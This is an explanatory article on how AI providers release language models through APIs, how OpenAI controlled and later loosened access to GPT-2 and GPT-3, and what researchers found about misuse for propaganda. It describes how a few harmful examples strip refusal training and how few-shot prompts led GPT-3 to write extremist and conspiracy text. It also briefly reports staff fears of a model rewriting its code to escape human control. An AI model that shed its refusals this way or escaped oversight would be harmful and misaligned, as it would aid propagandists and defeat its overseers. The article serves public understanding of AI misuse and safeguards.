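# Public release of AI models through APIs and the misuse that followed

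## What does it mean to release a language model through an API?

Releasing a language model through an application programming interface (API) means letting other people's software use it over the internet while the model stays on its owner's computers. An API lets one program send requests to another and get answers back. OpenAI, an American AI company, began offering its GPT-3 models through an API in June 2020, and Anthropic, DeepSeek and many others now sell access the same way. The company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it is called the provider.

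The main alternative to releasing a model through an API is to publish it so that anyone can download it. A provider that keeps the model on servers it controls can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who break its rules. Providers have had reason to do this, because customers soon used API access for spam, abusive role-play and propaganda, and in 2023 for an experiment called ChaosGPT, whose stated goal was to destroy humanity. How much misuse a provider can detect and stop depends partly on how the model itself works.

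### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates the training with a nursery rhyme. The model gets the word "Mary" and estimates how likely each possible next word is. The training software compares the estimate with the real next word, "had", and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make "had" more probable next time. The process repeats with "Mary had", and so on through a huge collection of web pages, books and forum posts. To write, the finished model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

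A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes a model as these numbers plus the code that uses them. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but the weights are cheap to copy. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts DeepSeek v3, a large Chinese model, at about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on an external hard drive. Anyone who has the file can run and alter the model.

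A prompt is the text that someone gives a model. OpenAI (2020) described its first API as a "text in, text out" interface. A customer sent a prompt, perhaps with a few examples of what they wanted, and the model continued the pattern. It was a base model, meaning one that has only learned to continue text. Base models are awkward to use. In CSET's example, the prompt "Now I will write a Python function to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit" produces working code, because code tends to follow such a sentence. If the user politely asks for the function instead, the model will probably return nothing useful. A base model will also reproduce the hate speech and dangerous information in its training text if the prompt makes them a likely continuation.

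A second round of training makes a base model more like an assistant. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI researchers had people compare answers to prompts from API customers, then trained GPT-3 to produce the kind of answer people preferred. The resulting model, InstructGPT, has the same architecture as GPT-3 and differs only in this extra training. Developers use similar methods to teach a model to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Refusals learned this way are stored in the model's weights, so further training can remove them. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a small number of harmful examples is enough to do this.

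### The path of one request

A five-person firm might sell a writing assistant to a thousand subscribers. It has no model of its own, so it pays OpenAI to use one through an API. The firm is called the application developer, and its subscribers are the end users. One subscriber, who owns a small hotel, might want the assistant to write two hundred fake positive reviews of the hotel.

The firm must first open an account with OpenAI and get an API key, a long string of characters that its software attaches to every request. OpenAI uses the key to identify the firm as the customer to bill and hold responsible. The hotelier has no account with OpenAI and may not know that OpenAI is involved. A thief who gets the key can send requests in the firm's name, so OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, urges them to revoke an exposed key promptly.

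The hotelier logs in to the firm's website and types the request. At this point only the firm can see it and has the first chance to stop it. OpenAI recommends that developers require users to log in (requiring a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further), limit the length of inputs and outputs, run a free moderation filter, have a person review outputs where possible, and give users a way to report problems. A firm with five employees may adopt only two or three of these measures.

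Next the firm's software adds instructions, for example that the model should help with business writing and keep a friendly tone, and sends everything to OpenAI. Instructions from different parties may conflict, so OpenAI ranks them by authority and trains its models to follow the higher-ranked one. If a user asks for help with making a bomb, OpenAI's safety rules take priority over anything the developer or user has written.

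OpenAI runs the text of a request through one or more classifiers, which are programs that label a request or an answer, for instance as allowed or forbidden. Classifiers can block acceptable text and miss forbidden text. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a set introduced with GPT-5 that sorts requests by level of risk. When a user looks suspicious, OpenAI may delay the answer while it runs more checks, and if the request fails them, the user may get no answer. If the request goes through, the model may still refuse it, and many systems also filter the model's output before anyone reads it.

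When the API returns the reviews, the firm can read and store them, and so can OpenAI for a limited time. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, which can include prompts, answers and the labels that classifiers gave them. Some customers don't want OpenAI to keep a copy, such as hospitals and banks with confidential records, and they can apply to have their content left out of the logs. If OpenAI agrees, they become responsible for making sure their users follow its policies.

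That arrangement makes some serious misuse harder to detect, as OpenAI acknowledged in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Such misuse shows only across many requests, but the automated checks available for these customers had looked at each request alone. Two hundred reviews of the same hotel look like fraud, for example, even if each one looks harmless by itself. OpenAI's solution is a system that searches for patterns in storage that the customer controls or that is encrypted with the customer's keys, and reports to OpenAI only the category and severity of what it finds.

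If the checks repeatedly flag an organisation's requests as high-risk, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. Because all thousand subscribers' requests reach OpenAI under one key, the other 999 would lose their writing assistant along with the hotelier.

To avoid this, the firm can attach a safety identifier to each request, a scrambled version of the user's name or email address that stays the same every time. OpenAI can then block that identifier without learning who is behind it. Intermediaries between developers and providers can pass the identifiers on too. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes such a service for requests to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. But the identifiers are optional, OpenAI currently applies the blocks to suspicious biology and chemistry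 requests, and a blocked user can return under a new email address unless the firm prevents it. Tse and colleagues, who count a provider's ability to monitor as an advantage of APIs over downloads, concede that providers still see little of what happens downstream. Once the text leaves the chain, neither OpenAI nor the firm can tell from its own logs whether the hotelier posted any reviews.

### Forms of release, and what a provider can undo

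If the hotelier had used ChatGPT instead, no other firm would have stood between the hotelier and OpenAI. ChatGPT is OpenAI's own finished product, with a chat window, web access and filters built around several models. OpenAI would hold the account and the conversation, and could ban the account directly.

These routes are part of a longer scale. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) distinguishes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. "Hosted" means use through the provider's own website or app, and "fully open" adds the training data and code to the weights. A provider can also restrict most of these levels to people it selects. The following five situations matter most for misuse.

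| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the provider can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The provider's own staff | Everything; outsiders may not even know that the model exists |
| Selected partners | Organisations that the provider has vetted | It can end a partner's access, provided that the weights stayed on its own machines |
| Open API | Developers with an account, and through them their end users | It can change filters, slow down or ban a customer, and replace or withdraw the model |
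| Chat product | Members of the public | The same as for an API, and it can ban individual end users itself |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware, or the money to rent it | Almost nothing; websites can take down their copies, but other copies survive |

An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes steps towards a goal without a new instruction each time. A coding agent reads files, writes programs and runs commands. Its provider sees a long series of actions rather than the conversation it would see in a chat product. Companies often report misuse of all these interfaces together, which makes it harder to tell how much the provider knew about the person responsible.

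*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a company hosting a model can do after release: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The company can do none of this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues add that a host can roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it. The opposite policy to open weights, called structured access, lets people use a model under the provider's controls without being able to copy or change it. Its supporters see those controls as a way to limit harm.

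Taking down a hosted model only partly undoes its release. In 2022 Meta put up a public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, and took it down within three days, after critics warned of disinformation, as Solaiman recounts. People could no longer produce text with the demonstration, but Meta could not recall what they had already produced.

A provider can release a model's weights later but cannot take them back, so the cautious approach is to start with few users and expand. This approach, called staged release, makes a model available in steps, to more people or in larger versions, while the provider watches for harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, in four sizes, with the largest model's weights coming out 264 days after the announcement, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). The Chinese company Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, did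 something similar with its model GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI widened access and added an API, and it released the weights last.

The gap between offering hosted access and publishing the weights is sometimes very short. Moonshot, another Chinese company, offered hosted access to its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models had no gap. Solaiman estimates that substantial research into a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, so eleven days leaves little time to learn from hosted access. A leak can also cut the hosted-only period short. In 2022, Stability AI planned to study its image generator Stable Diffusion in hosted form before releasing the weights, but they leaked after twelve days.

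Not everyone who can download a model has the hardware to run it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics chips needed for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model cost at least $200,000, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3. Smaller models run on a personal computer, though, and other companies host the large open-weight ones and sell access through their own APIs. The host then becomes the provider and can monitor and ban users, while the company that trained the model cannot.

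### Misuse and error

Misuse is any use of a model that its provider forbids because it harms people or is meant to harm them. In 2020, OpenAI said it would end a customer's access for uses that included harassment, spam, radicalisation, intentional deception and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). The invented hotel reviews clearly count as intentional deception.

Misuse is different from a model's own errors. If an honest hotelier asks an assistant to describe the hotel and it adds a swimming pool that isn't there, the model has failed, but nobody has misused it. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between malicious use, where someone intends harm, and malfunction, where a system does not operate as its developer or user intended. Both can occur in one event, as when a user tries to get forbidden text and a weakness in the refusal training lets it through. That still counts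 as misuse because the user was trying to get the forbidden text.

The same false sentence about a swimming pool could come from a dishonest hotelier who asked for it or from an honest one who didn't know the model had made it up. Providers have difficulty telling these cases apart because a classifier has only the text to go on. Deliberate misuse and model error also need different measures. Banning the dishonest hotelier does not stop the model from inventing pools for the honest one. A safeguard here means anything that makes misuse harder, including refusal training, filters, account checks and bans.

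Misuse also varies widely in scale. A government could use the same writing assistant to produce posts by imaginary citizens, which would be an influence operation, a campaign to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind it. For both the government and the hotelier, the harm the model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with other available means. The hotelier could type two hundred fake reviews in a few days, or pay a professional a small sum to write them, so the model's uplift in that case is small.

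## Why did OpenAI sell access to GPT-3, and how did it control who got it?

OpenAI chose to release GPT-3 through an API partly because of its experience with the model's predecessor, GPT-2. In 2019, fearing misuse, it withheld the largest version of GPT-2 for nine months before publishing the weights. It kept GPT-3's weights private, sold access to the model, and checked customers and their products before the products could go live. By the end of 2022 it had dropped most of those checks.

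### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters that could continue almost any opening with a page of coherent text. After further training on Amazon reviews, it could write reviews with a chosen star rating. OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked posts on social media, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). The company withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a version about 8% of the size.

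OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild the model. It hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give people time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it wasn't sure it was right. In May it decided to release the model in stages, published a version with 355 million parameters and shared larger ones with selected researchers. It published a version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

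OpenAI had already reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Later that month, in *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a full-size copy they had built at Brown University. For the last two months of the delay, therefore, anyone could download a model of that size.

The delay gave outside researchers time to study GPT-2. A Cornell team showed people New York Times articles and GPT-2 articles that a person had selected, as a propagandist might. In one group, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for the real ones. In a later Cornell survey, readers rated the credibility of the medium model's text at 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version's at 6.72 and the full model's at 6.91. Because the full model scored only slightly higher than the 774-million-parameter version, OpenAI became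 more inclined to release it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute also showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist or anarchist causes.

Detecting the text was harder than producing it. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, but the company thought a system in real use would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. If a detector were wrong about 5% of genuine text, a travel site using it on a million honest reviews would flag 50,000 of them as fake.

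In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". This offers limited reassurance, because people ran the published versions of GPT-2 on their own computers. OpenAI had no logs to check and had to rely on what it could find in public or hear from others. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

Zhang (2019) argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that OpenAI's caution was unwarranted. Zhang distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. On this view, restricting access is the only defence against destructive technologies, because knowing about a bomb doesn't protect anyone from it, but deceptive technologies lose most of their power once people know about them. Stalin's doctored photographs worked because few people knew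 that photographs could be faked, whereas Photoshop has been widely available for decades without much damage. Zhang also thought GPT-2 was too incoherent to be dangerous. For example, in OpenAI's showcase story about unicorns, the animals appear to have one horn in the first sentence and four in the next.

A reply in the same magazine, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended OpenAI, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The two sides disagree about whether knowing that fakes exist is a good enough defence. It probably helps against a single sensational fake, which readers can learn to doubt, but it helps less against fakes in bulk. A traveller who knows that some hotel reviews are fake still can't tell which ones, and honest hotels suffer from the general distrust.

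The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI should have withheld GPT-2 but objected to how it did so. OpenAI had given journalists, but not independent researchers, access before the announcement, and had published a list of possible harms rather than a proper risk assessment. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's use of the phrase "responsible disclosure", which in computer security means keeping a flaw secret until the vendor has fixed it. GPT-2 had no vendor who could fix the problem, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

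Vanya Cohen, who had worked on the Brown copy, thought the delay slowed defences more than replication, because large language models were the best tools for detecting text they had written. Others quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) were less critical. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, didn't think staged release had been much use for a model so easy to copy, but saw value in the precedent. OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, took a similar view and wanted the field to have some practice before the stakes rose.

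The critics look right about GPT-2 itself. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) put the cost of training a model of that class from scratch at about $20, and no flood of GPT-2 propaganda had arrived by then. Clark, looking back that year, compared the problem to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right. But the precedent lasted, and OpenAI had also learned that it could do very little about a model's misuse after publishing the weights. It gave this as a reason for handling GPT-3 differently.

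### Three reasons for an API

OpenAI launched its API on 11 June 2020. GPT-3, the model behind it, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020), the service began as a free two-month trial with a waitlist. The first testers included Reddit, the legal technology company Casetext and Latitude, which made the text adventure game AI Dungeon.

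OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over publishing the weights. First, the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that only big companies could have used the published weights, whereas smaller firms could afford to use the models through the API. Third, OpenAI could respond to misuse. Because it was hard to predict what people would do with the model, OpenAI felt it was "inherently safer" to start with a few users and widen access than to publish a model it couldn't take back.

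OpenAI was under financial pressure. In 2019 it had set up a for-profit arm to raise money for computing, and Microsoft had invested $1 billion and become its preferred partner for selling the technology. *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the chief executive, Sam Altman, borrowed a line from Walt Disney about making money to make more movies. Microsoft later took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, as VentureBeat noted, and that licence would have been worth little if anyone could download the model.

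The second reason is weaker than the other two. It explains why a small firm would want to rent GPT-3, but not why OpenAI should withhold the weights from those who could run the model themselves. A company can sell access to a model and also release its weights, as DeepSeek now does.

The first and third reasons both favoured an API, because a company has to keep a model's weights to itself if it wants to be able to cut off a spammer or a customer who doesn't pay. So we can't tell from the decision to launch an API whether money or safety mattered more to OpenAI. Cases where the two conflicted because a safeguard lost OpenAI customers are better evidence. In the first year OpenAI accepted such losses fairly often, as the rules below show.

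OpenAI's safety team apparently opposed the launch, then pressed for tighter controls, and was largely overruled, according to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to the journalist Karen Hao's book about OpenAI. Dario Amodei, one of the team's leaders, left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. GPT-3 was surprisingly good at writing code, and in this second-hand account, the team feared spam and propaganda less than the possibility that such a program might rewrite its own code and escape human control. GPT-3 was nowhere near able to do that. Vetting customers, OpenAI's main safeguard, would not have addressed that fear.

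### From private beta to production review

At first OpenAI controlled access by choosing its users, and in July 2020 it said that it had individually vetted everyone in the private beta. Vetting could work for a small group of testers, but OpenAI learned little from it about the people who would use the testers' products.

By 18 September OpenAI had added a second check, called production review. A developer with an API key could experiment freely, but needed approval before a product went live. OpenAI considered whether it currently supported that kind of use, how open-ended and how risky the application was, how the developer would deal with misuse, and who the end users were.

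"Live" had a broad meaning. A staff member told Cents, a developer who asked about the rule on OpenAI's forum, that review was compulsory once the model's output reached more than five people, even if they were colleagues or the product was only a search tool. Another developer in the same discussion planned to use GPT-3 to find musicians' names in public comments and then look them up in a database, so users would not see any text from the model. The staff member recommended a review for that too.

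Developers applied by filling in a form. OpenAI wanted a short video of each feature in use, including at least one attempt to enter something irrelevant or inappropriate. The form also covered the product's maximum input and output lengths, the type of customer, the volume of text and the planned safeguards. OpenAI normally replied within two working days. Tingiris (2021), in *Exploring GPT-3*, a handbook for developers, warned that OpenAI judged applications case by case, so the only way to know whether an application would pass was to submit it.

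The question about open-endedness had the most influence on what developers could build. OpenAI considered a product open-ended if it let people easily produce large amounts of text on any subject. Even someone who wanted to make propaganda would struggle to do it with a tool that turns customer complaints into a one-line summary, but could easily misuse a blank page with a "write" button. Developers could make a product less open-ended by limiting its topics or the length of its text, filtering the text, monitoring use, restricting who could log in or having a person approve each output.

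OpenAI turned this into detailed rules for each type of product. Developers quoted several of them on its forum:

- A tool that continued a user's text could add at most 30 tokens at a time. (A token is a word or part of a word, and OpenAI equated 30 of them with about two sentences.)
- A tool could not write a paragraph on a topic of the user's choice.
- A summariser might win approval if it accepted no more than a paragraph of input, or 150 tokens, and blocked text that OpenAI's filter labelled unsafe.
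- A chatbot needed a clear purpose, for business or for the user.

In February 2021, OpenAI also clarified that it did not allow tools that generated tweets or Instagram posts. Under these rules, the writing assistant from the previous section could hardly have been sold.

The rules annoyed many developers. In *Content Completer requirements library*, a forum discussion, one developer pointed out that Conversion.ai, an established company, was generating whole paragraphs while newcomers were limited to 30 tokens. Another had got 147 tokens from a rival product, ShortlyAI. An OpenAI employee answered that some products had older approvals, some belonged to selected partners and some used other companies' models. All of this may have been reasonable, but outsiders couldn't check it, and the developers suspected that OpenAI was protecting the companies that had arrived first.

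A chatbot developer complained in *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots* that the rules had changed halfway through the project and the product was no longer allowed. OpenAI justified its limits on chatbots in its documentation by citing dangers such as false medical advice, encouragement of self-harm and incitement to violence. The developer replied that these dangers did not explain the ban on romantic conversation, and that OpenAI simply wanted to avoid bad publicity. If so, the company's reputation was a third motive besides money and safety. The three are hard to tell apart from outside, because a scandal would also have hurt sales.

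### Limits, filters and bans

OpenAI gave each approved product a quota, which capped how much text it could process, and required developers to limit how fast individual users could make requests. These limits targeted bulk misuse such as spam. They would not have stopped the hotelier who wanted two hundred fake reviews. At 30 tokens each, the reviews would total 6,000 tokens, about as much text as a few minutes of ordinary use might process. OpenAI charged about $60 per million tokens for its largest model, so they would have cost around 36 cents, plus a little for the prompts.

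Developers could also run text through a content filter, which OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes as a classifier that labels text safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI set the filter to err on the side of caution, so it flagged a lot of harmless text, but it still could not distinguish fake hotel reviews from honest ones.

OpenAI monitored use and could terminate the access of customers who caused harm. In September 2020 it said it could also cut off applications with too few safeguards against misuse by their own users.

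One of these controls was a cap on the length of outputs. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains in a footnote that people had written long misleading articles by hand in known influence operations, so the company expected propagandists to want long texts from GPT-3. OpenAI later let a small number of customers generate longer text in a pilot study, and found that the cap had "little effect on policy violations". It came to believe that short posts that spread misleading content, or draw attention to it, might be the greater danger.

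The finding fits the hotel example, since a fake review needs only two sentences. But it calls for some caution because OpenAI published no figures and worked closely with its pilot customers, who may have been more careful than average. If so, long outputs would have looked safer in the study than they generally were. Still, the length cap had clearly burdened honest developers for two years, and OpenAI had found no clear benefit. It had based the cap on past propaganda campaigns, but much of the actual misuse was different, such as spam for dubious medical products.

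### How OpenAI loosened its controls

By March 2021 more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 and producing about 4.5 billion words a day. OpenAI's staff could review the applications' designs before launch, but they could not read all the text the applications produced. As the service grew, these reviews covered a smaller part of what could go wrong.

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI removed the waitlist, so any developer in a supported country could sign up and start experimenting. OpenAI (2021) credited progress on safety, in particular models that followed instructions better, the content filter and its ability to monitor for misuse. OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch, although IT Pro's *OpenAI tool previously thought 'too dangerous' for the public goes generally available* reported that this was unclear at the time. It also published a longer list of forbidden content, which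 included all sexual content meant to arouse because OpenAI's system could not yet reliably tell harmful examples from acceptable ones.

OpenAI ended case-by-case approval a year later, in two steps recorded in the changelog of its *Usage policies* (2026). From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their applications, but a new form let them launch without waiting for an answer if they complied with OpenAI's policies and attached an identifier for each end user to their requests. The identifier is now optional. In *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer pointed out that small firms would no longer face launch delays but could lose everything they had invested if they had misread the rules.

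The second step followed on 9 November, when OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register applications. Instead, it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. A notice quoted in *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI* explained that the change would prevent misuse more effectively and reduce "up-front friction for developers". Three weeks later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

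The first reason is plausible. A reviewer sees a two-minute video of a product at its best, whereas monitoring covers what people type. But OpenAI had been doing both since 2020 and could have continued. Better monitoring explains why dropping review might do little harm, but not how dropping it would prevent more misuse, unless that freed staff for monitoring. TechPlugged's *OpenAI will allow developers to include ChatGPT into their applications* adds a third reason, which OpenAI gave in March 2023, that it had approved the overwhelming majority of applications. That could mean that the review was mostly a formality, or that strict published rules had kept people from submitting the worst ideas. Misuse rates from before and after the change might settle the matter, but OpenAI has not published them.

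Other controls changed around the same time.

| Control in early 2021 | What replaced it |
|---|---|
| Waitlist and vetting of users | Open sign-up in supported countries |
| Review before launch | Automated and manual monitoring of live use |
| Separate rules for each type of product | A single set of usage policies, from February 2023 |
| Compulsory limits on output length | Advice to developers to limit inputs and outputs |
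| Filter with three labels | A free moderation filter for developers, plus OpenAI's own classifiers |

OpenAI kept rate limits and the power to terminate access. On the whole, though, it moved from checking customers in advance to catching misuse afterwards, and left more of the prevention to developers.

In March 2023 OpenAI opened an API for the model behind ChatGPT. *The company also launched a more powerful API* (2023) reports that OpenAI stopped training on API customers' data without their consent and introduced the 30-day limit on keeping that data. The limit was good for privacy, but OpenAI could then look back only a month in its monitoring, which had taken the place of review.

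Developers had to join a new waitlist for GPT-4, which OpenAI announced the same month. In July 2023 OpenAI opened the model to all API customers with a record of successful payments. Such a record shows that a customer has a working credit card and some history with the company, but not what the customer is building. OpenAI was still willing to restrict a new model for a few months, but it no longer asked to see each product first.

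From 20 November 2026, OpenAI again requires advance approval, but only for platforms that give other people direct access to its models. These platforms may have thousands of customers whom OpenAI cannot easily identify. Firms that only use a model to power their own product, like the one with the writing assistant, are exempt. OpenAI and its competitors also now restrict some of their most capable models to selected users.

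### Other providers and the joint principles of 2022

Some of OpenAI's rivals were less restrictive than it was at first. AI21, an Israeli company, opened its own API in August 2021 with a model about as large as GPT-3. AI21's *Responsible use* guidelines let developers who follow the rules serve live users "without any additional approval", and AI21 can suspend those who don't. OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement more than a year later. In *Length of outputs*, a forum discussion about products that wrote whole blog posts, one participant had pointed out that other providers were less restrictive and that some companies already used them. Developers who faced a strict rule at one provider could therefore move to another, and any misuse would move with them.

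Anthropic and Google gave outside developers access to their models more slowly than OpenAI did. On 14 March 2023, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Anthropic invited businesses to apply for access to its model Claude, which it had been testing with a few partners. The same day, Google offered selected developers an API for its PaLM models. Anthropic did not make its API generally available until March 2024. By then OpenAI's API had been open to sign-ups for more than two years, and Anthropic and Google could learn from OpenAI's experience.

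In June 2022 OpenAI, AI21 and Cohere, a Canadian provider that sold its models mainly to businesses, made an early attempt at a common standard by publishing joint principles for deploying language models. They recommended that providers prohibit misuse such as spam, fraud and astroturfing, and build systems to enforce the ban. Providers should also reduce unintentional harm, for example by testing models and documenting their weaknesses, and should work with outside groups and share what they learn.

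The EFF had asked in 2019 for independent researchers to reach a consensus before companies made such decisions. The principles were instead an agreement among three sellers, with no penalty for ignoring it, and each seller was free to choose its own methods. They suggested that a provider might use rate limits, content filters, monitoring and approval of applications before launch. OpenAI dropped the approval step five months later, which did not break the agreement.

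## What misuse did researchers expect from GPT-3, and what did their tests show?

Researchers worried most that people would use GPT-3 for disinformation, meaning false or misleading content spread on purpose. Tests in 2020 and 2021 showed that it could write extremist posts, news stories and persuasive tweets with little human help. The tests could not show whether propagandists would use it, or whether its text would reach many people and change their minds. Later research found that propagandists did adopt language models, but there is still little evidence of a large effect on the public.

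### Why disinformation came first

Much of the reasoning goes back to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018). Its 26 authors, including Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, considered technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. They divided the threats into digital security (such as hacking), physical security (such as drone attacks) and political security (such as surveillance and propaganda), so disinformation was only one of the dangers they covered.

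Their main argument was that software could reduce the labour needed for targeted attacks. An attacker usually has to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. Ordinary phishing sends everyone the same message and rarely works. Spear phishing, which tailors the message to one victim, works better, but someone has to research the victim and write the message. If software could do both jobs cheaply, more people could afford such attacks, and they could target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

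The argument applies equally to propaganda. Brundage and colleagues imagined campaigns that send personalised messages to voters in swing districts, and "denial-of-information" attacks, in which bots post so much noise that people struggle to find real information. They said these scenarios were not definitive forecasts. They also suggested that researchers look into "central access licensing models" as an alternative to full openness. OpenAI's API was a later, commercial version of that idea.

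In 2018 the public debate was more about video than text. Axios' *The U.S. is unprepared for the AI future* (2018) reported a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that AI threatened "the end of truth". One of its authors thought deepfakes, doctored videos of people saying or doing things they never did, were the biggest coming danger. GPT-2 drew attention to text the following year. A program that writes could help produce propaganda, which takes a lot of writing. Russia's campaign to influence the 2016 US presidential election had relied on hundreds of people.

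While releasing GPT-2 in stages, OpenAI tried to work out who might misuse it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes three tiers of potential attackers: unskilled people, moderately skilled programmers who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups, such as state-sponsored ones. People discussing misuse on online forums showed little technical understanding, and these discussions had declined by May 2019. OpenAI had much less chance of observing the state-sponsored groups, which had the most resources and motivation.

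In the same report, OpenAI's researchers called it "a substantial threat" that someone might build a public API for producing synthetic text at scale, which unskilled people could then misuse. They thought someone had a reason to build one because it was still difficult to get GPT-2 to produce convincing messages consistently without much human oversight. Seven months later, OpenAI launched its own text API, although it vetted the users.

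### Extremist text from a handful of examples

The Middlebury Institute researchers who had retrained GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda soon tried the same with GPT-3. OpenAI gave them access to the raw API through a programme for academics. *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) presented the results in September, three months after the API's launch.

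For GPT-2, the researchers had collected the manifestos of white supremacist mass shooters and trained the model on them for 10 to 12 hours, using a modest rented computer. The retrained model wrote convincing extremist text, but everything it wrote sounded like a manifesto. For GPT-3, they just put a few examples of the text they wanted into the prompt, a technique called few-shot prompting.

One test used questions about QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret satanic elite. Without examples, GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly accurate answers. When the researchers put three questions with conspiratorial answers before the test questions, it answered as a believer would. Adding the examples took seconds and required no technical training. Given other examples, GPT-3 wrote manifestos and forum threads with several invented members. It also wrote antisemitic comments in Russian from English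 descriptions, though with more grammatical mistakes than in its English.

McGuffie and Newhouse took each example they published from their first or second attempt with a prompt, to avoid showing only the best results. This makes it unlikely that they were lucky. But they studied extremism professionally, so they knew better than most users what to put in a prompt.

The researchers called OpenAI's preventive measures "strong" and worried more about unregulated copies of GPT-3. They thought that if someone built a similar model without safeguards, extremists would probably succeed in using it for propaganda with little experimentation. The experiment supports the worry about copies better than the praise for OpenAI. GPT-3 readily wrote extremist text, so any protection had to come from OpenAI's filters, choice of users and monitoring. The researchers used the API with OpenAI's permission,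 so their results don't show whether a real extremist would have got an account, or how quickly OpenAI would have closed it.

McGuffie and Newhouse also relied on their own judgement that the text would pass as genuine in extremist forums. They recommended a survey to check how believable and effective it was. They acknowledged that members of such forums might be hard to fool because they already distrust outsiders.

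### Six propaganda tasks

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, tried a wider range of uses over six months, again with free access from OpenAI. It used the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind the 2016 campaign, as its benchmark. CSET's *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021) divided the work of such an organisation into six tasks.

| Task | What GPT-3 had to write | CSET's assessment |
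|---|---|---|
| Reiteration | Many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial | Excellent, with little human involvement |
| Elaboration | A medium-length story from a headline | Good, and more consistent after extra training |
| Manipulation | A new version of a news article with a different slant | Reasonably good, in a small test |
| Seeding | New conspiracy stories in the style of QAnon | Easily imitated the style; the effect on followers was unclear |
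| Wedging | Messages meant to provoke or divide particular groups, such as members of a religion | Credible messages within minutes, with a person's help |
| Persuasion | Messages arguing for a position on foreign policy | Moved the opinions of survey respondents |

GPT-3 did best with short text. Ben Buchanan, one of the researchers, told WIRED, in an article reproduced on cur.at, that the model did not seem able to reliably write coherent, persuasive articles much longer than a tweet. This gives more support to OpenAI's rule against tools that generated tweets than to its cap on output length.

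A person could correct many of the weaknesses. For example, one generated news article about a protest in Washington in June 2020 called Donald Trump "Mayor Trump", which an editor could fix in seconds. CSET therefore concentrated on what it called human-machine teams, in which a person writes a prompt, picks the best results, adjusts the prompt and tries again. According to Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), the researchers concluded that no autonomous system of the time could replace the whole Internet Research Agency, but a few skilled people with GPT-3 could produce far more than they could write themselves.

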